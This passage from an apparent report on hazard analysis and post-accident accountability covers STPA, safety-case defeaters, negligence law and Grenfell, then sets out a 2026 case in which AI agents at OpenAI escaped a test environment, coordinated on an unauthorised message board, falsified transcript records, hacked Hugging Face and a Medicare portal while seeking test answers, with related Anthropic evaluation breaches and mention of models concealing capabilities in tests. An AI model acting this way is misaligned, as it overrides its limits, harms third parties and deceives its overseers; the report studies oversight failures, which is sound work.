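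Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as problems of control. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and asks what would happen if each command did not come, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time or lasted for the wrong length of time. Suppose the control room sends "start" while a fitter's hands are in the rollers. The team then looks for reasons this could happen. One might be that the fitter padlocked the neighbouring belt by mistake while the camera showed Belt 4 from an angle that hid him, in which case every device would have worked. But if the team left the night cleaners off the diagram, it would not examine any command that affects them. STPA also produces long lists without estimating how likely each item is.

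### Unknown hazards in automated driving

Two standards for automated vehicles address unknown hazards directly. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a working camera may fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard divides driving situations into four groups, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Developers reduce the known hazardous group by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. To reduce the unknown hazardous group, they have to find the situations in it through road tests, simulation and unusual combinations of conditions, and they keep monitoring after release. They cannot find every such situation, so they have to argue that the remaining risk from unknown hazards is low enough.

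UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider. For many of these, developers must justify any omission. This helps assign responsibility, because somebody has to decide to exclude a hazard that might otherwise have been overlooked. Developers also choose measurements to monitor in service and tie each one to a claim in the case. If the case claims that a car detects pedestrians at night, but near misses exceed the limit, the claim is wrong and someone has to find out why.

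Both standards are easier to apply because a car has one main job. A developer can state the roads, speeds and weather it designed the car for, and search for hazards within those limits.

### Recording doubts as "defeaters"

A defeater is a reason why a claim in a safety case might not hold. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. For example, "Fitters have been hurt with the padlock on" would rebut the claim that the padlock makes Belt 4 safe, while "We watched only day shifts" would undercut it.

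In Assurance 2.0, anyone who is uneasy about part of an argument can attach a doubt to it, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody then has to dismiss the doubt or turn it into a specific defeater and investigate. While the doubt is uninvestigated, the claim it concerns counts as unsupported, regardless of the evidence in its favour. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the claim regains its support. If it confirms the defeater, the developers must change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt. Refuted defeaters stay in the file for anyone who has the same worry later.

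Bloomfield and Rushby grade the risk from residual doubts:

- "Significant" means that one doubt alone exceeds the threshold for concern. The developers cannot accept it.
- "Minor" means that one doubt is tolerable, but many like it might not be. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred not.
- "Manageable" describes a group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
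- "Negligible" describes doubts so trivial that even a large number of them would not matter.

Only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain at the final assessment. These rules cover the state of the argument but not who accepted each doubt, so an organisation still has to record that person's name.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording defeaters. They drew up 16 criteria from a review of 46 papers and tried the form on a drone and a molecular device. Each card lists the defeater's status, what triggers it, the assumptions behind it, the limits of the remedy and the residual risk. Their drone card covers sensors that disagree about nearby obstacles, which happened in 15 of 100 test missions. It records that the proposed fix is not available on every airframe and that the drone may still miss another aircraft.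 Several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and the form should also discourage such empty entries.

However, Gohar and colleagues recommend recording contributors' expertise but not their identities, to protect privacy. A reviewer could then see that nobody on the team knew about radar, but not who accepted the risk. Teams could record expertise on the card and names in the hazard log. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills the file with easy objections and answers them all. They have not yet tested the cards with users, so it is unclear whether the cards make defeater hacking harder.

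### Estimating how many hazards remain

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of what both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose Team A finds 40 hazards and Team B finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. Team A found 24 of Team B's 30, or 80%. If that is also its success rate for hazards in general, its 40 finds are 80% of the total:

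total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different hazards, so about 4 remain unfound. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a range from none to about nine.

The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. Real teams tend to notice the same obvious hazards, particularly if they share a checklist or a training course. If there were 60 hazards, independent teams that found 40 and 30 of them would have about 20 in common (40 × 30 / 60). Four extra matches, caused by a shared checklist, would raise the overlap to 24 and lower the estimate to 50. The teams would then think they had missed 4 hazards when they had missed 14.

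Both teams may be unable to identify some hazards. If neither includes anyone who has worked nights, there could be another 50 night-time hazards without either list changing. The estimate is therefore usually too low. It can be too high if the teams divide the work between them, because their lists will then overlap less than chance would predict. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the hazards are.

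Operating experience gives another estimate. Suppose the depot runs Belt 4 for 3,000 hours and no new hazard appears. If new hazards appear at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none is e^(−3,000*r*). Setting this equal to 5% gives *r* = 3.0/3,000, or about 1 per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, the depot would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing one. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper bound is about three divided by the hours observed.

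Even under this bound, a belt that runs 6,000 hours a year could produce six surprises a year. The result also holds only for the conditions during those 3,000 hours, so a spring without surprises is poor evidence about December. It also assumes that somebody would have recognised a new hazard on seeing it.

The method does not work on its own for very rare disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby note that after *n* hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* without failure is about even. A developer would have to test for about 115,000 years to support the failure rate expected of airliners, which is about one catastrophe in a billion hours. Aviation avoids this by relying on prior confidence in the design. Someone already 95% sure that a system has no critical faults can expect roughly ten further failure-free hours for each one observed. But that confidence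 has to come from understanding the system and its hazards, so it is hardest to get when the hazards are unknown.

Either estimate can still give the owner of the search a good reason to keep looking, for example if it suggests that 20 hazards are missing, but an estimate of zero is a poor reason to stop.

### When to reopen the search

An incident, or a change to the system, its software or its users, calls for more than an update to the hazard log. The owner of the search should also reopen it, at least for the affected part of the system. Other triggers are:

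- an accident or near miss at another organisation with similar equipment;
- a new place or season, or a connection to another system;
- evidence that an assumption behind the search was wrong;
- new hazards appearing faster than the estimates allowed;
- a fixed date, in case nothing else prompts a review.

Someone has to notice each of these events, and that person is often not a safety engineer. For example, the depot's purchasing manager will hear first about a contract to carry car batteries. Gohar and colleagues add that current methods for safety cases typically have no way to revisit speculative doubts, such as an expected change in regulation. Writing a trigger beside the doubt, with the name of the person who would see the trigger occur, largely solves that problem. While the search is open again, the default owner decides whether the system keeps running.

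### "Reasonably foreseeable" and hindsight

The Ministry of Defence requires its teams to identify and manage all "foreseeable" safety risks. English negligence law also generally makes people liable only for harm of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable. The leading example is Roe v. Minister of Health, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1954. In 1947, a hospital had stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped through cracks too fine to see and paralysed two patients. The patients lost because nobody at the time knew that this could happen. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," said Lord Justice Denning. He added that a hospital that did the same after the danger became known would be negligent.

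The test is what a reasonable person in the team's position should have foreseen, so failing to look for a hazard is no defence. The exact chain of events does not have to be foreseeable. In Hughes v. Lord Advocate (1963), a boy suffered burns when a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and exploded. He won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, the depot could be liable for the battery fire if it should have expected crushed parcels to catch fire for some reason.

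Hindsight makes the test harder to apply fairly. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave people similar evidence about whether a city should guard against a flood. Three-quarters of those who had to decide beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for deciding against the precaution.

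That is a reason to improve the evidence, not to abandon the test. Without any standard of foresight, the managers who looked least for hazards would be the safest from blame. A dated record of the team's search gives a later judge better evidence, though it can hurt the team if it includes a warning they ignored. The judge should ask what a competent team would have found on that date with the same information, and ideally ask experts the same question before telling them about the accident.

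People are less to blame for a hazard they could not have foreseen, but once it has appeared, the default owner still has to deal with it.

### Systems whose uses nobody can list

HAZOP needs a statement of what the system is meant to do, which is hard to write for a general-purpose AI model that can produce poetry, software or legal advice. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many risks of general-purpose AI may not yet be fully understood or observable. The methods it describes include threat modelling and rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities. These outsiders may have different blind spots from the developer's staff.

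Frontier AI developers have promised little in this area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports how SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 scored between 0 and 10% on commitments to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, might reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process designed to find them.

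The scores measure written commitments, not practice. Anthropic, for instance, had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but received no credit for it, because SaferAI assessed only the frameworks. Anthropic has since replaced the May 2025 policy that SaferAI assessed. Even so, if a framework names no process for the search, it is hard to see how an outsider could hold anyone responsible for it.

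Most of the companies also fail to explain why they leave risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying exclusions, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Cohere did explain that it excluded nuclear risks and models that copy themselves because it considered the research immature and often lacking clear theories of how harm would occur. Outsiders can at least dispute that reasoning, and better research would be an obvious reason to reopen the question. Feakins and colleagues ask who decides when a fault such as a badly specified goal counts as a hazard. If only catastrophes are in scope, a model that flatters vulnerable users may have no hazard owner, however many people it harms.

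Testing has the same bias towards familiar dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, by the kind of risk they examine. Most test for known problems with fixed triggers. Thirty-three test for behaviour that researchers expect but do not yet understand, and only two test for entirely unforeseen problems. Fixed tests are badly suited to finding them, so the low number is a less serious failing than it seems, but good results on the other benchmarks provide very little evidence about unknown hazards.

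STPA seems the most promising of the three search methods for AI, because it can analyse people, software and institutions together and can find hazards that arise without any component failing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that it could identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends it as a check on existing practice. The paper applied STPA only once, to a published scenario, so it cannot show how much STPA would miss across all the uses of a model.

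The two estimates transfer badly to AI. Red teams that use the same AI model to invent attacks will probably miss the same ones. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours with a new model and find no new hazard. If a million people then use it for ten minutes a day, that adds up to about 167,000 hours of use daily, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 167 encounters with new hazards each day. This bound assumes that the public behaves like the testers. Stelling and colleagues also mention that a model might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests, in which case the testing hours would provide little evidence of safety.

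Defeaters are easier to adapt, since anyone can write down a doubt about any claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AI and tentatively adds a category, "contextual doubt", for outside events that affect safety but that the developer cannot control. It suggests monitoring the safety case while the model is in use as one way to manage such doubts. Closing a defeater is much harder than writing one down. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. Nobody has that understanding of a frontier model, so the doubt about whether the search for hazards was adequate has to stay open, with an owner who reviews it at every release.

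A default owner is at least as useful here as at the depot, because more of the hazards will turn up after release. But one developer's default owner cannot cover every company involved. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to list the dependencies between companies or who is responsible where their systems meet. If a firm builds a medical chatbot on another company's model, each may assume that the other has tested what the chatbot says about overdoses. Their contract could name a person on each side to receive reports of new hazards, and make the firm that runs the chatbot responsible for each hazard until the developer accepts responsibility in writing. That firm can switch off the chatbot the same day, but it cannot retrain the model, so it also needs a deadline for the developer's reply.

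## Reconstructing who knew and who decided after an accident

After an accident, an investigator works backwards from the harm to the decisions that allowed it. A good hazard log makes this faster but is not enough on its own, because people also make decisions in corridors, on the phone and by doing nothing. The person named in the log may not be the one who decided.

### Five steps, on Belt 4

Suppose that on 9 February 2026 a night fitter at the parcel depot loses two fingers in Belt 4. He was clearing a jam without the padlock on the power switch, and the control room restarted the belt. Stuart Lomas, the operations director, had accepted the residual risk four months earlier.

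The investigator starts by preserving records. She copies the camera footage first, because the system records over it after 14 days. She then copies the hazard log with its history of changes, the control room's computer log, the rotas, the training list, and the emails and phone messages of everyone involved. She notes who collected each item and when. She interviews people separately, before they have read one another's accounts.

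Next she builds a timeline, converting all the times to a single clock. The control-room computer runs six minutes fast, so without a correction the belt would seem to restart after the fitter's call for help. For each event she records the time it happened, the time each person learned of it and the time somebody wrote it down, which can be weeks apart. An email shows only that somebody sent it, so she also needs evidence that the recipient read it.

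The third step is to list the decisions, including decisions to leave things alone. For each, she records who made it, who had the authority to make it, what they knew and what they could easily have found out. On 5 January the purchasing manager replaced the agency supplying night fitters. Lomas had written in October that a change of agency would reopen the entry for Belt 4, but nobody reopened it. The purchasing manager was entitled to change the agency and may never have seen the hazard log. Alan Frew, the hazard owner, would have known what to do but may not have heard about the new agency.

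She then looks for records that ought to exist. A change of agency should have produced a message to Frew, a reopened entry and a new training list. If there is no message, perhaps nobody sent one, somebody deleted it, or the two of them spoke in person instead. Each explanation would mean a different failing, so she checks the mail server and both diaries before choosing one.

The last step is to change one decision, keep everything else the same, and ask whether the accident would still have happened. Suppose the January footage shows that the new, untrained fitters left the padlock off in 18 jams out of 30, or 60%. Frew's supervisors had seen trained fitters do this in one jam out of 30. In every 100 jams, training would have prevented almost 57 of the 60 omissions, so there is about a 94% chance that it would have prevented the one in this accident. The calculation assumes that the two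 groups are otherwise alike and that training makes nobody less careful. The trained fitters may also have been more careful because a supervisor was watching. If trained fitters normally leave the padlock off in 15% of jams, the chance falls to 75%, still well above the "more likely than not" standard of a civil court.

A decision can pass this test and still have been reasonable. If Lomas had spent £1.5 million on the new junction, the parcels would not have jammed there and the fitter would not have lost his fingers. The refusal was therefore a cause of the injury, but whether Lomas was at fault depends on what he knew in October and whether the price was grossly disproportionate to the risk as it then appeared.

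### Investigations without blame, and inquiries that criticise

Air accident investigators follow this procedure but do not judge anyone, under the no-blame rule in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Their reports usually refer to "the commander" or "the controller" instead of naming people. States must also keep witness statements and cockpit recordings from being used for anything other than accident investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

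England's High Court had to strike that balance after a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people. Sussex Police asked the court for material held by the air accident investigators. In 2016 it released cockpit film but refused to release what the pilot had told the investigators, partly because pilots might be less open in future if police could read their statements. The police could still investigate, but had to gather their own evidence.

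The weakness of the Annex 13 approach is that a finding such as "the operator's procedures were inadequate" doesn't identify anyone, so relatives learn what happened but not who should answer for it. Public inquiries in Britain can go further by criticising people by name. A minister sets up an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005, and its chair can compel people to testify and hand over documents. Haddon-Cave did not have those statutory powers when he reviewed the loss of the Nimrod, but he also criticised people by name.

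Section 2 of the Act gives an inquiry no power to determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. If the chair could declare a witness guilty, the witness would lose the protections of a trial, because nobody at an inquiry faces a charge or a claim, the chair decides which questions to pursue, and witnesses have only a limited chance to cross-examine one another. Under the same section, the chair should not hold back a finding merely because readers may infer liability from it. An inquiry can therefore find that a company behaved dishonestly, but a prosecutor or claimant must then prove the case again in court.

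Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, the chair of an inquiry must not publish explicit or significant criticism of a person without first sending them a warning letter and giving them a reasonable opportunity to reply. The letter sets out the criticism, the facts behind it and the supporting evidence. Lawyers call this practice "Maxwellisation", after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court over a 1971 report in which government inspectors judged him unfit to run a public company. He lost in the Court of Appeal in 1974, but inquiries still adopted the practice.

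Warning letters catch mistakes, which matters when a paragraph in the report can end someone's career. Recipients can argue with the chair but cannot veto the findings. The process takes months, and because the letters are confidential, bereaved families cannot answer the recipients' replies.

### Whether naming people stops them reporting

Many safety specialists think that people hide their mistakes if admitting them may bring blame. The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where air traffic controllers once risked prosecution over incidents they reported. In 2001 a new law made the reports confidential and protected those who filed them, except in cases such as gross negligence. It also made it an offence not to report an incident. The following year, reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from 15 to 980, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international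 group of aviation safety specialists.

Many of the 980 were probably trivial, so reports of aircraft coming too close together are a better measure. These rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, presumably because controllers had not been reporting the rest. But the law introduced protection and a duty to report at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the increase.

The reply from supporters of the "just culture" that Haddon-Cave recommended depends on telling honest mistakes from culpable ones. The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), recommended a substitution test, which asks whether another person with the same training would have acted the same way in that situation. If so, blaming the individual is pointless, and the investigator should look at the training and the situation. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and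 former airline pilot, objected in *Just Culture* (2007) that the line between an honest mistake and negligence is a judgment somebody has to make. If the employee's manager makes it, staff have little reason to trust the result.

The Danish figures support protecting people who report their own errors. They provide little evidence about managers who receive a report and do nothing, and inquiries mostly name managers. A sensible rule would keep the reporter's name confidential and let the inquiry publish the names of those who had the authority to act on the report. This rule is hard to apply when the reporter also had that authority, as when a supervisor reports a fault and then keeps the machine running.

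An inquiry can also separate naming people from punishing them. During the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use witnesses' oral evidence against them personally. Witnesses who might otherwise have refused to answer had to explain themselves in public, and the chair could still criticise them.

### Grenfell Tower: everyone relied on someone else

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding installed during a recent refurbishment. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, chaired the Inquiry, whose final report came out on 4 September 2024.

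A tenant management organisation ran the building for the council and commissioned the refurbishment. Studio E was the architect, Rydon the main contractor, Harley Facades the cladding subcontractor and Exova the fire engineer. The council's building control department checked compliance with the regulations. The Inquiry found that Studio E, Rydon and Harley did not properly understand their own obligations, or paid little attention to them, and that each assumed somebody else was responsible for fire safety. Harley apparently thought the others, and ultimately building control, would make sure the design was safe.

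In its draft fire strategy of 2013, Exova wrote that the changes would have no adverse effect on external fire spread, but that a future issue of the report would confirm this. Exova never produced that issue. In hazard log terms, the confirmation was an open action with no due date, but others on the project treated the draft as an answer. The Inquiry blamed Exova for not finishing the strategy, and the tenant management organisation for not making sure that somebody finished it.

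The Inquiry had a vast number of emails and contracts, but some records were missing. A project manager at the management organisation told it that she had thrown away her notebooks from the refurbishment because she believed the formal records contained the same information. She may well have been right, but nobody can check that without the notebooks.

With so many parties involved, the last step of the procedure points to several of them. The architect, the contractor, the fire engineer and the council's inspector could each have stopped the cladding by asking what it was made of and how it burned. Each can argue that the others would have let it through anyway, which is the excuse that Thompson rejected. The Inquiry dealt with this by judging each party against the job it had taken on. It also found that the cladding and insulation manufacturers had engaged in "systematic dishonesty",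 although Arconic, which made the panels, denied misleading anyone.

The Inquiry recommended that an application to build or refurbish a higher-risk building should include a statement from a senior manager at the principal designer, confirming that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make the design as safe as the regulations require. After an accident, investigators would then at least have a named person to question first. In 2024 prosecutors expected to need until the end of 2026 to decide on criminal charges, more than nine years after the fire.

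### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

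Two reports on the breach appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's own runs to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The other is a 91-page joint investigation by METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises.

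| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all data from 7 July onwards |
| Main records | Security alerts, system records, and the agents' training and test runs | More than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by agents, about 1,300 transcripts, and talks with nine researchers |
| Agents' conduct | Sequence of events, and how training encouraged the behaviour | How agents cooperated, what reasoning they produced and what they concealed |
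| Human decisions | Several, with dates and job roles | Outside the agreed questions |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, established a great deal about the agents' conduct. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators obtained records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents had tried to alter the records, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. These were all small-scale, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained wide control of the system that held it.

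There was too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort it. Only about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading without questioning it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

These problems matter most for judging the agents' motive, on which the accounts differ. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. Hugging Face's investigators, who reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the hacked company's side, also thought the agents wanted test materials and solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated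 scorer worked. They had the best evidence because they could read the agents' reasoning. However, the agents' motive makes little difference to who was responsible for supervising the test.

### What people at OpenAI knew

For human decisions, OpenAI's own report is much the better source. Its staff appear by role and never by name.

| Date in 2026 | What people did or knew | Questions an investigator would still ask |
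|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Whom did the team tell, and could it stop the training run? |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents in a cyber test. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it | Who received the advice, and what were the reasons? |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions | Why had the earlier observations not reached the leaders in charge of incident response? |
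| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed | Who approved this, and on what evidence? |
| 19–20 July | Responders investigated a new alert, stopped the tests and connected the activity with Hugging Face | Who could have stopped them sooner? |

The entries for June and July show that knowledge inside the company had not reached the people with the authority to use it. Responders knew by 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board and its significance on 5 and 6 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

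Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. That is fair for the company as a whole, but it does not distinguish people who saw a warning and did nothing from people who never received it. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight is a weaker defence for 7 July, because by then responders had found that agents had seized control of an internal service, and anyone restarting the tests had good reason to ask how they had done it.

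Each decision would have had a different effect if it had gone the other way. If on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they would have ended that run, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched from 7 July onwards and used a different weakness. Stopping in June would have helped only if it had led somebody to examine the whole arrangement. Refusing to restart on 7 July would have prevented the later runs. Whether it would also have prevented a similar attack in August depends on whether OpenAI would have used the time to find the remaining weakness, which nobody knew about. The effect of acting in May is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had the message board, and some kinds of misconduct increased during the training, so earlier action might have produced a better-behaved model.

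OpenAI itself makes such a claim, saying that its present monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert had reached people on 27 June, and they let the test continue. The more important change is a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI also plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restarting tests, which suggests they were not clear enough in July.

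None of this requires OpenAI to publish the names of its on-call staff. They may have been junior, and any colleague might have given the same advice, which is Reason's substitution test. The case for naming whoever approved the restart is stronger, because that person either was senior enough to decide or had been left to decide without the authority. An outside investigator should have all the names, whether or not they are published.

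### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models, and they praise its staff for being forthcoming. OpenAI twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data, and gave them far more data. Still, OpenAI chose the dates covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the agents and the test. None of the questions covered the decision of 27 June, which fell within the dates, or the observation of 26 May, which did not.

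OpenAI's power to redact was a further limit, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. A company can be deterred from cooperating just as an air traffic controller can be deterred from reporting. A statutory inquiry avoids this problem because the company must cooperate.

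A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR had proposed a wider investigation in July, which would also examine root causes and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even that proposal concentrates on why a model misbehaved, so someone would have to add the question of who let the test continue.

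### The Australian Medicare portal

While reviewing other test runs after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that one of its agents had entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to OpenAI, the agent had been looking for answers during an evaluation and did not reach any personal health records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An agent gains access to non-public Medicare statistics |
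| By 12 August | OpenAI has documented the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a publicly listed address |
| 11 September | Somebody at the agency sees the email |
| Late September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

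The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the dates of the access, the email and the hearing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and texts released on 23 November, gives the dates of 12 August and 11 September. It puts the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, which was still 18 June GMT, so anyone who confused the two time zones could think there had been two breaches.

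OpenAI took 55 days to document the access because it failed to detect it sooner. People at the company then knew about the breach but decided to wait, and another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anybody in Australia. Kwon, speaking candidly for the company, told the hearing that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to notify people with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear.

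An email on 12 August would have come too late to prevent the June breach, but it would have given the agency four more weeks to examine its logs, close the gap and look for other intruders. The delay therefore belongs in a list of decisions that affected how well the harm was limited, separate from the decisions that caused it. The agency also failed to detect the breach on its own, and Kwon agreed with a suggestion that it might never have done so without OpenAI's email.

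The government's records also show a delay after the news arrived. It took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, according to Information Age. OpenAI had written to a general address rather than to a named person, so an official who was slow to pass on the message could say that nobody had told them to handle it. Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have used more channels. An investigator can get these details only from internal correspondence, and Australia released its side within about ten weeks of the email.

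### When another organisation runs the test

OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach on its own systems. Responsibility is harder to trace when a developer supplies the model and an outside company builds or runs the test. The developer can blame the tester for failing to isolate the test from the internet, the tester can blame the developer for not warning it what the model might do, and both may be right.

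Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in one case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The article describes what the agent did but not who set up or monitored the test. Calling the evaluations "misconfigured" also leaves out who chose the configuration and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking it.

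An investigator could settle much of such a dispute by dividing "the test" into separate jobs: choosing which safeguards to switch off, deciding what the agent could connect to, confirming that the isolation worked, and watching the run with the power to end it. The contract should show who had each job, and the messages between the companies should show what each knew about the model. If each company had assumed that the other had checked the isolation, they would have repeated the mistake made at Grenfell. The tester would usually be the right owner for the network and the developer for warnings about the model, but either should be able to stop the run.

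Each company also holds only some of the records. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators made the connection quickly because evidence found at OpenAI matched evidence Hugging Face had gathered independently. A developer and its tester have less reason to share evidence with each other if each expects the other to sue, so their contract should require both to preserve records and share them with an investigator.

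### California's lawsuit and the missing records

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

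OpenAI had earlier said that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta and OpenAI could both be right. Nobody at OpenAI told an agent to attack Hugging Face, but people did decide to run the tests, to continue one on 27 June and to resume on 7 July, and California's case concerns decisions like these.

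The two sides also differ over when OpenAI knew. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's own report, an internal alert came first, on 19 July, and contact with Hugging Face the next day revealed the connection. Some staff had known since May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. All three dates can be correct if one refers to the unauthorised access, another to the internal alert and the third to the attack. A timeline that records what each person knew and when would show this.

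Much of the dispute is about records. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had given investigators little more than public material and a few dozen redacted communications. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public, and notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Without details of the others, outsiders cannot tell whether the same people or kinds of decision were repeatedly involved.

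IBTimes UK also reports an allegation that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, OpenAI's systems detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before a human intervened. If this is true, faster detection had not solved the problem seen on 27 June, that an alert achieves nothing until somebody with authority acts on it.

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add parties later, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. The complaint names no individual as a defendant. In June, in a separate case about ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General sought to hold Altman personally liable. Suing the chief executive would not reveal who approved the restart on 7 July. California may find out if someone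 at OpenAI recorded the decision and the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents.

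## What laws and AI developers' documents say about who is responsible

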